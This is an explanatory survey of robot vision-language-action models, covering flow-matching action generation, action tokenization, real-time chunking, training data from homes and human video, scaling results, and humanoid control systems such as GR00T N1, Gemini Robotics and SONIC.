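Suppose a chunk contains a single number whose correct value is 0.6, and the noise is −0.4. The velocity is 0.6 − (−0.4) = 1.0, so each of the ten steps adds 0.1, taking the value from −0.4 to 0.6. In training, the network might be given this example at τ = 0.3, where the noisy value is 0.3 × 0.6 + 0.7 × (−0.4) = −0.1. The sampler reaches the same value after three steps.

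The case with two valid actions shows why this method avoids the bottle. In this example, half the demonstrations go right, with the value 0.6, and half go left, with the value −0.6. A noisy value could have come from either group, so the network learns the average velocity over both, weighted by how likely each is given that value. The table shows how the value changes if the network predicts this average exactly.

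| Steps taken | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 | 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Only 0.6 is valid | −0.40 | −0.30 | −0.20 | −0.10 | 0.00 | 0.10 | 0.20 | 0.30 | 0.40 | 0.50 | 0.60 |
| 0.6 and −0.6 equally common | −0.40 | −0.36 | −0.32 | −0.29 | −0.25 | −0.23 | −0.21 | −0.23 | −0.31 | −0.45 | −0.60 |

When two actions are valid, the value first drifts towards zero, their average. As the noise shrinks, a negative value becomes much more likely to have come from a demonstration on the left, so the velocity changes direction. Starting from noise of +0.4, the value would have ended at +0.6. The network learns an average, as in the bottle example, but it averages velocities at each noise level, and the ten steps move the value to one side or the other.

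### What π0's tests showed

Black and colleagues ran ten trials per task for each model. They gave partial credit on most tasks, so a robot that correctly sorted 6 of 12 objects from a table scored 0.5.

| Test | Tasks | Compared with | Result for π0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| After pretraining only | 5 | OpenVLA and Octo, trained on π0's data | Best on all five, near-perfect at shirt folding and easy table clearing |
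| Following step-by-step instructions | 3 | A smaller model that did not start from a VLM | Followed instructions more accurately |
| New tasks after task training | 5 | OpenVLA, Octo, ACT, Diffusion Policy | Generally best |
| Long tasks, such as folding laundry and packing eggs | 7 | π0 without pretraining or without task training | More than half the maximum score on every task |

Some of the seven long tasks took up to 20 minutes, and the researchers had not solved any of the seven with other methods. But a model that scores above one half can still fail often. Ten trials are enough to show the large gaps in these tests, though too few to rank models with similar scores.

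OpenVLA was at a disadvantage in the comparison with π0. The researchers had no time to train it for as long as π0, although a copy of π0 with equally short training also beat it. More importantly, OpenVLA predicted one action at a time, which is poorly suited to controlling robots at 50 Hz, however good the rest of the model is. The smaller model had 470 million parameters and π0 had 3.3 billion, so comparing them can't separate the benefit of the VLM's earlier training from the benefit of size.

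On the new tasks, ACT and Diffusion Policy, which learn each task from scratch, did better than the pretrained OpenVLA and Octo, whose pretraining had apparently helped little with dexterous work. π0's pretraining helped more, in some cases doubling the score of a copy trained from scratch, and the gain tended to be larger when the new task resembled the pretraining data. In the task of putting a plastic container in a microwave, π0 clearly led with one hour of demonstrations, but with five hours the other methods did about as well.

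### FAST: fewer tokens for the same movement

Other researchers kept the tokens and compressed them. Pertsch and colleagues developed FAST after their curve experiment. It uses the discrete cosine transform, which JPEG images also use, to describe a series of numbers as a sum of waves, from slow to fast. A smooth movement consists mainly of slow waves, so the amplitudes of most other waves are close to zero.

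For example, if a joint's next four positions are 0.1, 0.2, 0.3 and 0.4, the transform in its usual scaling gives about 0.50, −0.22, 0.00 and −0.02. FAST multiplies these by ten and rounds them to 5, −2, 0 and 0. Reversing the steps gives 0.12, 0.20, 0.30 and 0.38, so the largest error is about 0.02. FAST then orders the numbers for all joints from the slowest wave to the fastest and merges frequent combinations, such as long runs of zeros, into single tokens. Because of this order, the model predicts the overall shape of the movement before its details.

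FAST reduces one second of shirt folding from 700 tokens to an average of 53. For a single arm at 5 Hz, the reduction is only from 35 to 20, because recordings at low rates contain less repetition. A version of π0 that outputs FAST tokens matched the original with a fifth of the computing time for training. It also followed instructions more closely in one set of tests.

It was much slower on the robot, however. Pertsch and colleagues found that it took about 750 milliseconds to generate each one-second chunk of actions, compared with about 100 for the original π0. Each token requires another pass through the full language model, whereas flow matching repeats only the small action expert. *FASTer* (2025) reduces this delay by generating tokens in blocks. It also learns its compression from robot data, as do several other successors that *ActionPiece* (2026) reviews.

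### One pass, or plain text

OpenVLA-OFT predicts all the actions of a chunk in a single pass instead of generating them step by step. To do this, it adds empty slots for the actions to the model's input and lets every slot attend to every other. A small added network converts the outputs into continuous numbers, and training minimises the absolute error between these numbers and the demonstrated actions.

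On LIBERO, a simulated benchmark with one arm and four sets of ten tasks, OpenVLA's average success rate rose from 76.5% to 97.1%, compared with 94.2% for π0, and it produced 26 times as many actions per second. The high score is weak evidence of how the model would perform in unfamiliar scenes, since it had trained on 500 demonstrations for each set of tasks. On a real ALOHA robot, OpenVLA-OFT beat π0, ACT and Diffusion Policy by up to 15 percentage points in average success rate. Much of OpenVLA's earlier deficit against π0 therefore probably came from how it output actions. For ALOHA, the researchers also had to strengthen the instruction's influence on the image features, because policies with several cameras tended not to follow it.

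OpenVLA-OFT can avoid the bottle without a random starting point because it is trained on absolute error rather than squared error. If 60% of operators pass on the left and 40% on the right, predicting the left gives an average error of 0.4 × 20 = 8 centimetres, while predicting the centre gives 10. Training therefore favours the more common side, and the centre is as good as either side only in an exact tie. *Fine-Tuning Vision-Language-Action Models* also tested a diffusion version, which did about as well but needed 50 passes per chunk. That result and Lazzati and colleagues' finding that trained policies seldom show split behaviour suggest that generative models matter less for narrow sets of demonstrations than the bottle example implies. ACT's collapse without its style variable is evidence against this. Kadam and Parsa recommend direct regression for narrow fine-tuning and describe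 flow-matching experts as the current default in the most advanced systems.

*VLA-0* (Goyal, Hadfield and colleagues, 2025) writes each action as ordinary numbers in text, so the VLM needs neither new parts nor a changed vocabulary. On LIBERO, it beat every method trained on the same robot data, including OpenVLA-OFT. It also beat π0 and other models with large-scale robot pretraining, although it had none itself. On a real robot, it did better than SmolVLA, a small open model trained on a large collection of real recordings. A good training procedure can evidently make up for a plain output format. But numbers in text take at least as many tokens as bins, so the format does not make generating actions faster.

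### Keeping the backbone's knowledge

Training the action expert can damage the VLM it is attached to. During training, the software works backwards through the network from each error to calculate how every weight should change. In π0, these corrections, called gradients, pass from the untrained expert into PaliGemma, whose weights then change to suit an expert that at first produces little more than noise. In tests by Pertsch and colleagues on an unfamiliar tabletop, the original π0 often ignored its instructions, while the version with FAST tokens followed them more closely.

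*Knowledge Insulating Vision-Language-Action Models* (2025) blocks the gradients that would flow from the expert into the backbone. The expert still learns to produce continuous movements from the backbone's internal results, but its errors no longer change the backbone. The backbone instead learns about robots by predicting FAST tokens, and it can continue to train on images and text. When the robot runs, the expert alone generates the actions, which avoids slow token-by-token generation.

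In a table-clearing test, the insulated model followed instructions better than π0 and learned as quickly as the version with FAST tokens. The FAST version also cleared the table well but took twice as long because it had to generate its tokens one after another. Insulation thus combined the quick learning of tokens with the quick movements of flow matching. On LIBERO, however, VLA-0 beat an insulated version of π0.5, π0's successor.

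### Moving while the next chunk is computed

π0 takes 73 milliseconds to compute a chunk of actions, but the robot needs a command every 20 milliseconds, so each computation lasts about as long as four actions. Many systems paused the robot between chunks, which slowed the work and added stops that were not in the demonstrations.

If the robot keeps moving, the new chunk may not fit the old one. For example, the old chunk may take the gripper over an obstacle and the new one under it. Switching between them causes a violent jerk, and averaging them steers the gripper towards the obstacle. ACT's developers had averaged overlapping chunks to smooth its motion, with a gain of 3.3 percentage points, but the π0 team found that averaging made their policy worse.

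Black, Galliker and Levine (2025), in *Real-Time Execution of Action Chunking Flow Policies*, treat the task like filling in a missing part of a picture. Their method, real-time chunking, starts computing a new chunk while the old one is still running. With π0's chunks of 50 actions, a new chunk after every 25 and a delay of four, the new chunk has three parts:

- The method fixes actions 1 to 4 to the values in the old chunk, because the robot will have carried them out before the new chunk is ready.
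- Actions 5 to 25 also exist in the old chunk, but the robot has not reached them yet. The method pulls the new values towards the old ones, strongly at first and then less and less, so the policy can still respond to the latest images.
- Actions 26 to 50 lie beyond the end of the old chunk, and the policy generates them freely.

The pull works during flow matching. At every step, the software estimates where the current noisy chunk will end up:

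$$\hat{A} = A^{\tau} + (1-\tau)\,v_\theta(A^{\tau}, o)$$

In the earlier example with one valid action, the noisy value at τ = 0.3 was −0.1 and the velocity 1.0, so the estimate is −0.1 + 0.7 × 1.0 = 0.6. If the old chunk had 0.5 in that place, the software would adjust the velocity to bring the estimate closer to 0.5. The weight on this adjustment is 1 for the first four actions, 0.89 for the fifth, 0.19 for the fifteenth and about 0.001 for the twenty-fifth. The method needs no further training and works with any diffusion or flow-matching policy.

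The researchers tested real-time chunking with π0.5 on six two-armed tasks, including lighting a candle with a match and plugging in a network cable. They ran ten trials for each combination of task, method and delay, 480 in all. The extra calculation raised the computing time from 76 to 97 milliseconds, but the robot still completed more work per unit of time with real-time chunking than with pausing at every delay. The difference was statistically significant only with 100 or 200 milliseconds of added delay. Added delay did not measurably slow the robot with real-time chunking, but made it steadily slower with pausing. Averaging overlapping chunks failed altogether at both added delays because the arms shook so much that they triggered the robot's protective stop.

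Real-time chunking also finished tasks sooner even when the researchers didn't count the other method's pauses, which suggests that the smoother motion led to fewer mistakes. However, the robot still can't react during the fixed actions. With six of them, as in the tests without added delay, the robot can't respond for at least 120 milliseconds if someone moves a cup just after the camera takes a picture.

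Later methods avoid the extra calculation by adapting the policy during training. *VLASH* (2025) shifts the joint angles in the training data to allow for the delay, so the policy learns to plan from where the arm will be when the chunk is ready. *Real-Time Robot Execution with Masked Action Chunking* (2026) adds no computing time on the robot and can still be combined with corrections made while the robot runs.

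## Unfamiliar homes and broader training data, 2025 to 2026

By early 2025, VLAs could fold laundry and pack eggs, but their developers usually tested them in rooms much like those in the training recordings. A household robot would have to work in unfamiliar kitchens, with drawers and cups that appear in none of its training data. In April 2025, Physical Intelligence presented π0.5, a successor to π0 meant to work in new homes. In *π0.5*, Black, Brown and colleagues (2025) ran every experiment in rooms absent from the training data.

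### What π0.5 learned from

The most relevant data were about 400 hours of recordings from about 100 homes, in which operators steered wheeled robots with two arms through household chores. That is little beside the 10,000 hours behind π0, and these recordings supplied only 2.4% of the examples in the first stage of training. The rest came from other sources:

- Robot arms without wheels recorded tasks in a wider range of homes, because they were lighter and easier to transport.
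- Laboratories supplied recordings from many types of robot, including the Open X-Embodiment collection.
- Web data consisted of images with captions, questions and answers, or the locations of objects.
- Annotators divided the longer robot recordings into subtasks and labelled each in words, for example "pick up the pillow".

The second stage added the action expert and focused on successful episodes recorded in homes. It also used a new kind of demonstration, in which a human expert guided an already trained robot through a chore by telling it which subtask to do next.

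When someone asks π0.5 to clean the bedroom, it writes a subtask, then generates one second of movement to carry it out. One network acts as both the high-level and the low-level policy, as in the variant of RT-2 that wrote a plan first. The movement depends on the subtask but not on the original request, so the arms will carry out even a badly chosen subtask. Black and colleagues saw the robot open and close a drawer several times while putting things away.

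### Cleaning tests in unseen homes

The researchers took the robots to three real homes and ran ten trials of each task, such as putting dishes in the sink or clothes in a laundry basket. Most tasks took two to five minutes. The robots consistently made progress in all three homes, and they scored about as well there as in the mock kitchens and bedrooms the researchers used to compare models.

The scores include partial credit. When the task is to put four dishes in the sink, the robot earns a point for each dish it picks up and another for each it places in the sink. If it picks up all four but drops two on the floor, it gets six of eight points, or 75%. Putting an object in a drawer is worth four points, one each for picking it up, opening the drawer, putting it in and closing the drawer. A robot that did the first three steps on every attempt but never closed the drawer would also score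 75%, without ever completing the task.

The testers compared models on four tasks with ten trials each, so each model's average comes from about 40 trials. They alternated between models so that changes in the room would affect all of them. They excluded trials cancelled because of robot failures or lack of time, which could raise a model's average if its own behaviour contributed to the failures.

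To find out how much the number of homes mattered, Black and colleagues trained versions of the model with mobile-robot data from 3, 12, 22, 53, 82 and 104 locations. Every version saw the same number of distinct training samples, so only the variety of the data differed. The average score generally rose with the number of locations. The version trained on 104 locations scored about as well as a control model that had also trained on data from the test rooms.

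The other data sources were essential to this result. A model trained only on the mobile-robot data from the 104 locations did significantly worse than the one trained on the full mixture. So did a model trained only on data from the test rooms, even though the full mixture included no data from those rooms.

### Which data mattered

The researchers also removed one source of training data at a time and asked the robot to move a named object, with four others on the counter. A robot that ignored the instruction would pick the right object about 20% of the time. The table gives the results from Physical Intelligence's announcement of the model, *π0.5* (2025). The first figure in each cell is how often the robot chose the right object, and the second is how often it also put the object in the right place.

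| Training data | Familiar kinds of object | Unfamiliar kinds of object |
|---|---|---|
| Everything | 86% / 83% | 94% / 94% |
| Without web data | 86% / 82% | 80% / 74% |
| Without laboratory data from other robots | 74% / 67% | 67% / 49% |
| Without arms recorded in other homes | 66% / 57% | 33% / 31% |

Recordings from other homes made the largest difference, even though they came from a different type of robot. Without them, the robot chose the right unfamiliar object only a little more often than chance. Removing web data made almost no difference with familiar objects but lowered the score by 20 points with unfamiliar ones. The test used only five unfamiliar objects, including a funnel and a pair of safety goggles. The full model did better with these than with familiar objects, so the two sets were probably not equally hard, and comparing figures within a column is safer than comparing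 them across a row.

On the four full cleaning tasks, removing either kind of data from other robots lowered the score significantly. Removing web data had no statistically significant effect, but 40 trials per model are too few to rule out a moderate benefit. In another experiment, the researchers kept the full model for controlling movement and replaced only the part that chose subtasks. A replacement trained without web data did significantly worse, which they take as a sign that web data helps mainly with deciding what to do next. That is plausible, but it does not explain why removing web data from the whole model had no clear effect on the same kind of task.

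Much of the benefit of subtask labels came from training on them, whether or not the robot wrote down subtasks while working. The full model, which did write them down, performed best. A model that trained on the labels but went straight from the request to movements came second, and a model that never trained on them did significantly worse. The experts' spoken guidance also mattered, although it made up only about 11% of the subtask examples for mobile robots. GPT-4, choosing from a list of common subtasks, did worst of all. It dates from 2023 and had no training on these robots, so its result is weak evidence about the general models of late 2026.

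π0.5 still had trouble with unfamiliar drawer handles, and sometimes its own arm hid the spill it was meant to wipe. It also had little memory, which made it a poor fit for chores that involve several rooms or require remembering where things belong.

### Recording people in place of robots

If variety matters this much, developers need recordings from many more places, but robots are expensive to move and slow to steer. Robot datasets have still grown. Kadam and Parsa report that LingBot-VLA, a model from the company Robbyant, trained on about 20,000 hours of robot data. For its successor, described in *From Foundation to Application* (2026), Wu, Wang and colleagues collected about 90,000 hours from 20 types of robot and kept 50,000. They discarded episodes with jerky signals or little robot movement, and recordings whose video did not match the joint positions.

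The largest collections, however, now come from people. In one approach, people use a handheld gripper with a camera and sensors that track its movement. This records the gripper's path through space, as a robot's recording would, without requiring a robot on site. The electronics company Xiaomi used such devices to collect more than 100,000 hours of recordings in homes, shops, factories, offices and outdoor spaces. *Xiaomi-Robotics-1* (Guo, Jin and colleagues, 2026) describes how a vision-language model labelled all of it in about two weeks. Software cut each recording into clips of equal length, and the model described how the gripper and the objects had changed during each clip. A second training stage used about 10,000 hours of data, mostly from robots, to teach the robot-control model to control real arms and to follow commands instead of descriptions.

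The other approach uses ordinary first-person video of people's hands. Kadam and Parsa report 20,000 hours of it for GR00T N1.7, NVIDIA's model for humanoid robots. Wu and colleagues added 10,000 hours of it to their robot data. This video is even cheaper, but it contains no record of the actions.

These totals are hard to compare because an hour of video contains less information about movement than an hour of robot recordings. Kadam and Parsa also found that many papers report the amount of their training data in incompatible units or not at all.

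### Recovering actions from video

To turn hand movements into training data, software has to separate them from the movements of the camera. If a person with a head camera leans forward 10 centimetres while holding a cup still, the cup comes closer in the image, as if the hand had pulled it in. Wu and colleagues first estimate the camera's path from the way the background shifts. They then estimate the pose of each hand relative to the camera in every frame. Combining the two gives the hand's path through the room. For training, they convert the future part of that path into the viewpoint of the current frame:

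$$p_{\tau}^{C_t} = T_{C_t \leftarrow W}\; p_{\tau}^{W}$$

Here p with the superscript W is the hand's position in the room at a later time τ, and T is the transformation from room coordinates to those of the camera at time t. If the hand will be 60 centimetres along the room's forward axis and the camera is now at 10 centimetres, facing the same way, the target is 50 centimetres ahead of the camera. Later head movements do not change this target. The method fails when the hands are out of view or the estimates jump, and the team's filters removed about half of the original 20,000 hours.

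In *Emergence of Human to Robot Transfer in Vision-Language-Action Models*, Kareer, Pertsch and colleagues (2025) tested whether a robot can learn from recordings of people. They treated people as one more kind of robot. From points on the palm, middle finger and ring finger, they computed a pose for each hand that corresponds to a gripper's pose. They did not estimate how far the hand was open, so the model had to learn gripping from robot data alone. They then trained π0.5 further on 14 hours of human recordings and an equal share of robot data from the most similar tasks.

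| Task | What only the human data covered | Robot data only | With human data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tidying a spice rack | A new kitchen | 32% | 71% |
| Tidying a dresser | A new home | 25% | 50% |
| Clearing a table | New objects, such as kitchen tools | 53% | 63% |
| Sorting eggs into two cartons | Sorting by colour | 57% | 78% |

The first two rows show success rates, and the third shows a score for correctly placed objects. The egg figure is sorting accuracy, and the 57% result is close to what random placement would achieve.

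The gains from human data depended on the model's earlier training. Kareer and colleagues found no benefit when they started from a VLM without robot training, or from a model trained on only a quarter of the usual variety of scenes and tasks. The benefit was clear with three quarters or more, and adding data from other types of robot increased it. The internal representations of human and robot recordings also overlapped more in the models with broad pretraining. Human video may therefore be able to supplement a large robot dataset but not replace one.

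The human recordings also suited the tests unusually well, because people made them in the target rooms or with the target objects, repeating each task and keeping their hands in view. The results show that a few hours of such recordings can stand in for robot demonstrations of the same task. They worked nearly as well as data from the target robot on the eggs and the dresser, but less well on the table. The study does not show that a robot can learn as much from recordings of people going about their day.

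### Latent actions

Many web videos don't show the hands clearly enough to track. A different method learns its own code for what changed between two frames. During training, one network receives both frames and compresses the difference into a short code, called a latent action. A second network receives only the first frame and the code, and predicts the later frame. Since the first frame already shows the scene, the code only needs to describe what moved. A VLA can then learn to predict these codes from an image and an instruction, without any recorded actions. A small decoder trained on robot data then translates the codes into commands for a particular arm.

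Kadam and Parsa list LAPA and UniVLA among the models that use this approach. Its weakness is that a code can also capture a moving shadow or a shaking camera, because these change the picture too. VLA-JEPA, another model in their survey, predicts a compact representation of the later frame instead of its pixels, so training does not reward it for reproducing irrelevant visual detail.

### One action format for many bodies

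Recordings from 20 robots and several thousand hands need a common format to go into the same model. Wu and colleagues use a list of 55 numbers with a fixed place for each body part. Fourteen are for arm joints, 14 for the position and rotation of the two grippers, 2 for gripper opening, 12 for finger joints, 4 for the waist, 2 for the head and 3 for the moving base, and 4 are reserved. A single arm with seven joints and a gripper fills 15 places, and padding fills the rest.

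A shared list doesn't guarantee that the same number means the same movement, which was the problem with Open X-Embodiment. Guo and colleagues therefore express each arm movement relative to the gripper's current pose:

$$a_{t+i} = (T_t)^{-1}\, \hat{T}_{t+i}$$

T_t is the gripper's current pose, measured from the robot's base, and the second T is the target pose i steps later. If one robot moves its gripper from 40 to 45 centimetres in front of its base and another moves from 90 to 95, both actions become "5 centimetres forward". The team also gave all grippers, including the handheld ones, the same definition of forward. Other models add a label to the input. π0.5's prompt specifies whether the actions are joint positions or gripper poses, and X-VLA learns a separate set of input numbers for each dataset and robot.

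Such labels carry a risk. He and Xu cite evidence that mixed datasets can teach a policy to recognise which dataset a scene came from and act accordingly, instead of learning what the scenes have in common. The proportions of the mixture also change results substantially, and adding badly matched data can make a robot perform worse than if it had trained on its own data alone. Training on more varied bodies can still help. Ai, Dai and colleagues trained one policy in simulation on about 1,000 computer-generated bodies with two, four or six legs, and it then controlled real robots without further training.

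### Does robot learning follow scaling laws?

In language modelling, a scaling law is a formula that predicts how far a model's error will fall as its data, size or computing grows. The usual form for data is a power law:

$$E(D) = c\,D^{-\alpha}$$

E is the error, D is the amount of data, and c and α are constants fitted to experiments. If α were 0.1, ten times as much data would reduce the error by about 21%, and halving the error would take about 1,000 times as much data. *Scaling Laws for Pre-training Agents and World Models* also reports such power laws in imitation learning. But the constants depended heavily on design choices such as the tokenizer, so developers can't apply one model's constants to another.

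Generalist AI has made the strongest claims for robots. Its *GEN-0 / Embodied Foundation Models That Scale with Physical Interaction* presents a model trained on 270,000 hours of real-world recordings. After further training on a set of tasks, the model's error in predicting the next action fell in a regular way as the number of pretraining recordings grew. *Training power laws translate to robotics* adds that models with fewer than seven billion parameters eventually stopped improving with more data. The company's *GEN-1*, which introduces the next model, states that as the company scaled up, performance improved together on every task it tracked without task-specific training. According to *From folding boxes to fixing vacuums, GEN-1 robotics model hits 99% reliability*, GEN-1's data had grown to more than half a million hours, which people collected with pincers worn on their hands. GEN-1.5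 has since followed.

The law that GEN-0 established concerns prediction error, which doesn't by itself determine how many tasks a robot completes, as the slow eight-bit version of OpenVLA showed. Guo and colleagues provide better evidence because they measured both. They trained a five-billion-parameter model on different amounts of handheld recordings, gave each version the same second stage of training, and tested it on four household tasks in unseen rooms. Prediction error fell with more data, and success on real robots rose:

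| Hours of handheld recordings | None | 2,500 | 10,000 | 20,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Success in unseen rooms | 26% | 53% | 69% | 75% |

The first 2,500 hours doubled the success rate. After that, each doubling of the data added six to eight percentage points on average. Success was still rising at 20,000 hours, but the researchers did not measure what the other 80,000 hours contributed. Four data points are too few to show whether success follows a particular formula, and the gains can't continue at this rate indefinitely because success can't exceed 100%. With 20,000 hours of data, success also rose with model size, from 61% with about two billion parameters to 75% with five billion and 79% with ten billion.

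Other studies also found gains from larger or more varied training data, though over narrower or different ranges. Kadam and Parsa report steady gains on later tasks for LingBot-VLA as its robot data grew from 3,000 to 20,000 hours. π0.5's scores rose with the number of locations while the amount of data stayed the same. "More data" can therefore mean more hours, more places or more kinds of robot, and a scaling law found for one can't be assumed to hold for the others.

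Most of this evidence comes from companies testing their own models. He and Xu graded 185 papers that claim a benefit from reusing data or models across tasks, robots or settings. In 145 of them, the comparison isolated the effect of the reused data or model, but only 15 of those also reported how much results varied. They found no independent replication that met their definition.

Outside tests suggest that models trained at large scale are still far from reliable. *XPolicyLab* (2026), a shared system for running robot models on common benchmarks, includes results from August 2026 for RoboDojo, a set of 42 simulated tasks. The leading model, G0.5, completed 14.9% of its attempts, Xiaomi's model completed 13.9%, and π0.5 completed 6.9%. Xiaomi's model and π0.5 differ in much more than their data, so the comparison can't show how much of the gap between them is due to scale.

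## Humanoids and the split between reasoning and control, 2025 to 2026

Most of the robots in the tests so far stood on wheels or on a table. If their model took half a second to answer, they could simply wait. A humanoid on two legs can fall over while it waits, because an upright body behaves much like a pole balanced on its end. If nothing corrects a small lean, the horizontal distance x between the ankles and the body's centre of mass grows as

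$$x(t) = x_0 \cosh\left(t\sqrt{g/h}\right)$$

where x₀ is the distance at the start, g is 9.81 m/s² and h is the height of the centre of mass. With h at 80 centimetres, one centimetre becomes 1.4 centimetres after a quarter of a second, 3 after half a second and 17 after a full second, which is about the distance from an adult's ankle to the toes. A real humanoid can bend its hips or take a step, but it has to start in time. It also disturbs its own balance whenever it lifts a box or reaches for a shelf.

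A humanoid's balance controller typically sets new joint targets every 20 milliseconds, and large models respond more slowly than that. *Gemini Robotics* (2025), Google DeepMind's paper on a VLA derived from its Gemini models, reports that engineers had to cut the response time of the model's largest part from seconds to under 160 milliseconds.

### One network, two systems or a planner

Kadam and Parsa distinguish three ways to combine slow reasoning with fast movement. They count π0 as a single network, like OpenVLA, because its action expert draws on the VLM's tokens at every layer. This gives the expert full access to what the VLM has computed, but the whole model must run before the robot can respond to a new image. Action chunks keep the robot moving during this delay but don't shorten it.

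A dual-system model joins a slow vision-language model (VLM) to a smaller, fast action module. The VLM supplies internal features instead of words, and the action module turns them into movements. Developers train the two together, so the VLM can learn to produce features that the action module can use. But an engineer can't read those features to find out why the robot reached for the wrong cup.

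In a hierarchical system, a planner gives readable steps to a separately trained controller. Hi Robot's planner outputs short instructions in words and accepts corrections from the user while the robot works. HAMSTER's planner draws a path on the camera image. Because such paths are easy to label, it can learn from easily collected data recorded elsewhere. But a phrase such as "go to the table" omits many details, and Jiang, Chen and colleagues (2025) object in *WholeBodyVLA* that a humanoid controlled this way may walk to a spot from which it can't grasp the object well.

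### GR00T N1 and its successors

NVIDIA's *GR00T N1* (2025) presents an open dual-system model for humanoids. Its VLM has 1.34 billion of the model's 2.2 billion parameters and runs at 10 Hz on a data-centre graphics processor. The action module generates chunks of 16 actions in four flow-matching steps and controls the robot at 120 Hz. The module takes features from the VLM's 12th layer instead of the last, which made the model faster and raised its success rate. Small networks specific to each type of robot convert its joint angles into a common format and the module's output back into commands.

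The 120 Hz figure is the rate of individual actions, which the model computes in chunks of 16. Each chunk takes 63.9 milliseconds to compute, so the model can produce about 250 actions a second. But all the actions in a chunk depend on the same camera image, so the model can respond to only about 15 new images a second.

NVIDIA had 88 hours of its own humanoid recordings. The researchers trained video generators on them and produced 827 hours of artificial robot video with new instructions. In simulation, they expanded a small set of human demonstrations into 780,000 episodes, or 6,500 hours, in 11 hours of computing. They also inferred latent actions from videos of people.

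On a real GR-1 humanoid, GR00T N1 averaged 76.8% after further training on the test tasks, compared with 46.4% for Diffusion Policy. With a tenth of the task data, they averaged 42.6% and 10.2%, respectively. The researchers gave partial credit and ran ten trials for nearly every task. The gap is large, but it is little evidence about the effect of the dual-system design, because Diffusion Policy had no pretraining and the comparison included no single-network VLA.

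Training on the test tasks also removed a skill. The pretrained model could pick up an apple on the robot's left, pass it to the right hand and put it in a basket. After the training, it failed to do this because the demonstrations used only the right hand. All of these tests took place at a table and did not involve walking.

NVIDIA documented the later versions only in release notes, which Kadam and Parsa summarise:

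| Version | Vision-language part | Main changes |
|---|---|---|
| N1.5 | Eagle 2.5, kept unchanged during training | Simpler link to the action module, new training objective for learning from first-person human video |
| N1.6 | A version of Cosmos-Reason-2B, with its top four layers trained | Action module doubled to 32 layers, actions relative to the robot's current state, over 10,000 hours of robot data |
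| N1.7 | Cosmos-Reason2-2B | Action module back to 16 layers, chunks of 40 actions, one action format for human hands and robots, 20,000 hours of human video |

N1.6 was also the first version whose listed training data included a humanoid that walks and handles objects. The clearest reported gain came earlier, with N1.5, which followed instructions on the GR-1 93.3% of the time, compared with 46.6% for N1. NVIDIA describes N1.7 as comparable to N1.6, with better generalisation and instruction following. Because these later versions have no papers, outsiders can't check their results as closely as those for N1, or tell which of the many changes caused the improvements.

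### Gemini Robotics in the cloud and on the robot

The large backbone of Google DeepMind's Gemini Robotics runs in the cloud, and a smaller decoder on the robot's computer produces the actions. The system takes about 250 milliseconds to go from a camera image to an action chunk, but Kadam and Parsa list an effective control rate of 50 Hz. At that rate, the robot carries out about 12 commands before it can respond to a new image. That delay is acceptable for ALOHA 2, the two-armed tabletop robot on which Google recorded thousands of hours of demonstrations, but too long for keeping a humanoid upright. According to Kadam and Parsa, *Gemini Robotics* does not explain how the two parts are connected or trained, so the model's design is hard to compare with GR00T N1's.

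Google also released Gemini Robotics-ER, an embodied reasoning model. Such a model is a VLM that locates objects, plans a task and monitors progress, but leaves the movements to other software. *Gemini Robotics 1.5 brings AI agents into the physical world* (Parada, 2025) describes how the next version works with a VLA. If someone asks the robot to sort rubbish by local rules, the reasoning model looks up the rules on the web and gives the VLA one step at a time.

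The VLA, Gemini Robotics 1.5, can itself reason in words before it moves. When asked to sort laundry by colour, it first works out that white clothes go in the white bin and everything else in the black one. It then selects a step, such as putting the red sweater in the black bin, and describes the movement needed, such as bringing the sweater closer to make it easier to pick up. A variant of RT-2 had done something similar, writing a plan of one short sentence before acting.

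Gemini Robotics 1.5 also transferred skills between robots. Parada reports that tasks shown only on ALOHA 2 during training worked on a two-armed Franka robot and on Apptronik's humanoid Apollo. Google calls the method Motion Transfer, but Kadam and Parsa found no description of how it works.

The model was weakest at new movements, which had also been RT-2's weak point. Google DeepMind's *Gemini Robotics 1.5* reports scores for progress through a task, with a maximum of 1. The model scored 0.83 in familiar conditions, 0.81 with changes in appearance and 0.76 with new instructions, but 0.54 when the test required new movements.

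### Training a controller to keep its balance

A humanoid that walks while it works needs a whole-body controller, a fast controller that keeps it balanced while its limbs move. Developers usually train one in simulation, where a fall does no damage. They used to write a separate reward for each behaviour, so a controller trained to walk did not learn to crawl or get up. *SONIC* (Luo, Yuan and colleagues, 2025) instead trains one controller to copy many kinds of recorded human movement.

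The NVIDIA team started with about 700 hours of motion capture, which records the positions of a person's body parts over time. Software converted the movements to the proportions of the Unitree G1, a humanoid with 29 motorised joints. The team then removed movements that the robot could not perform in the simulator, such as climbing stairs, which left 611 hours. In simulation, the controller receives the next part of a movement and readings from the robot's joints and motion sensors, and it outputs a target position for every joint. At each step t, it earns a reward

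$$r_t = R(s_t^p, s_t^g) + P(s_t^p, a_t)$$

Here s^p is the state of the robot's body, s^g is the recorded movement it should copy, and a is the action. R increases as the body matches that movement more closely, and P penalises jerky or unstable motion. The controller learns by reinforcement learning, trying out actions and gradually favouring those that lead to more reward.

Because a simulator never matches reality exactly, the team varied the simulated robot's physical properties, pushed it at intervals and added errors to the target movements. The largest controller has 42 million parameters, less than 2% of GR00T N1's total, and took a week to train on 128 graphics processors. On the robot's own computer, it takes one or two milliseconds per decision and runs 50 times a second.

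On types of movement absent from training, the largest controller succeeded 99.6% of the time in simulation and the smallest 98.0%, so the largest failed about a fifth as often. The real robot completed 123 of 124 movements, with one attempt at each. A movement counted as failed if the height of the pelvis, a hand or a foot differed from the recording by more than 25 centimetres. This detects falls, but a robot could drift across the room and still succeed. The real robot's feet were off by 5.4 centimetres on average, compared with 2.9 in simulation, which matters if it has to step on something small.

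SONIC can copy a movement but can't select one for a task, so Luo and colleagues connected it to GR00T N1.5. During SONIC's training, a separate network learned to compress each short stretch of movement into 64 numbers, each with 32 possible values. GR00T N1.5 outputs these 64 numbers and 14 more for the hands, and SONIC converts the 64 into joint targets for the body. This resembles a hierarchy with a separately trained controller, except that people can't interpret the numbers that GR00T N1.5 passes to SONIC.

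The combination completed five kinds of task 75% of the time on average, with 10 to 20 attempts per task and no partial credit. It put an apple on a plate in 18 of 20 attempts. The hardest task was to pick up a drinks can, walk to a bin, step on the pedal to open the lid and throw the can in, which it did in six of ten attempts.

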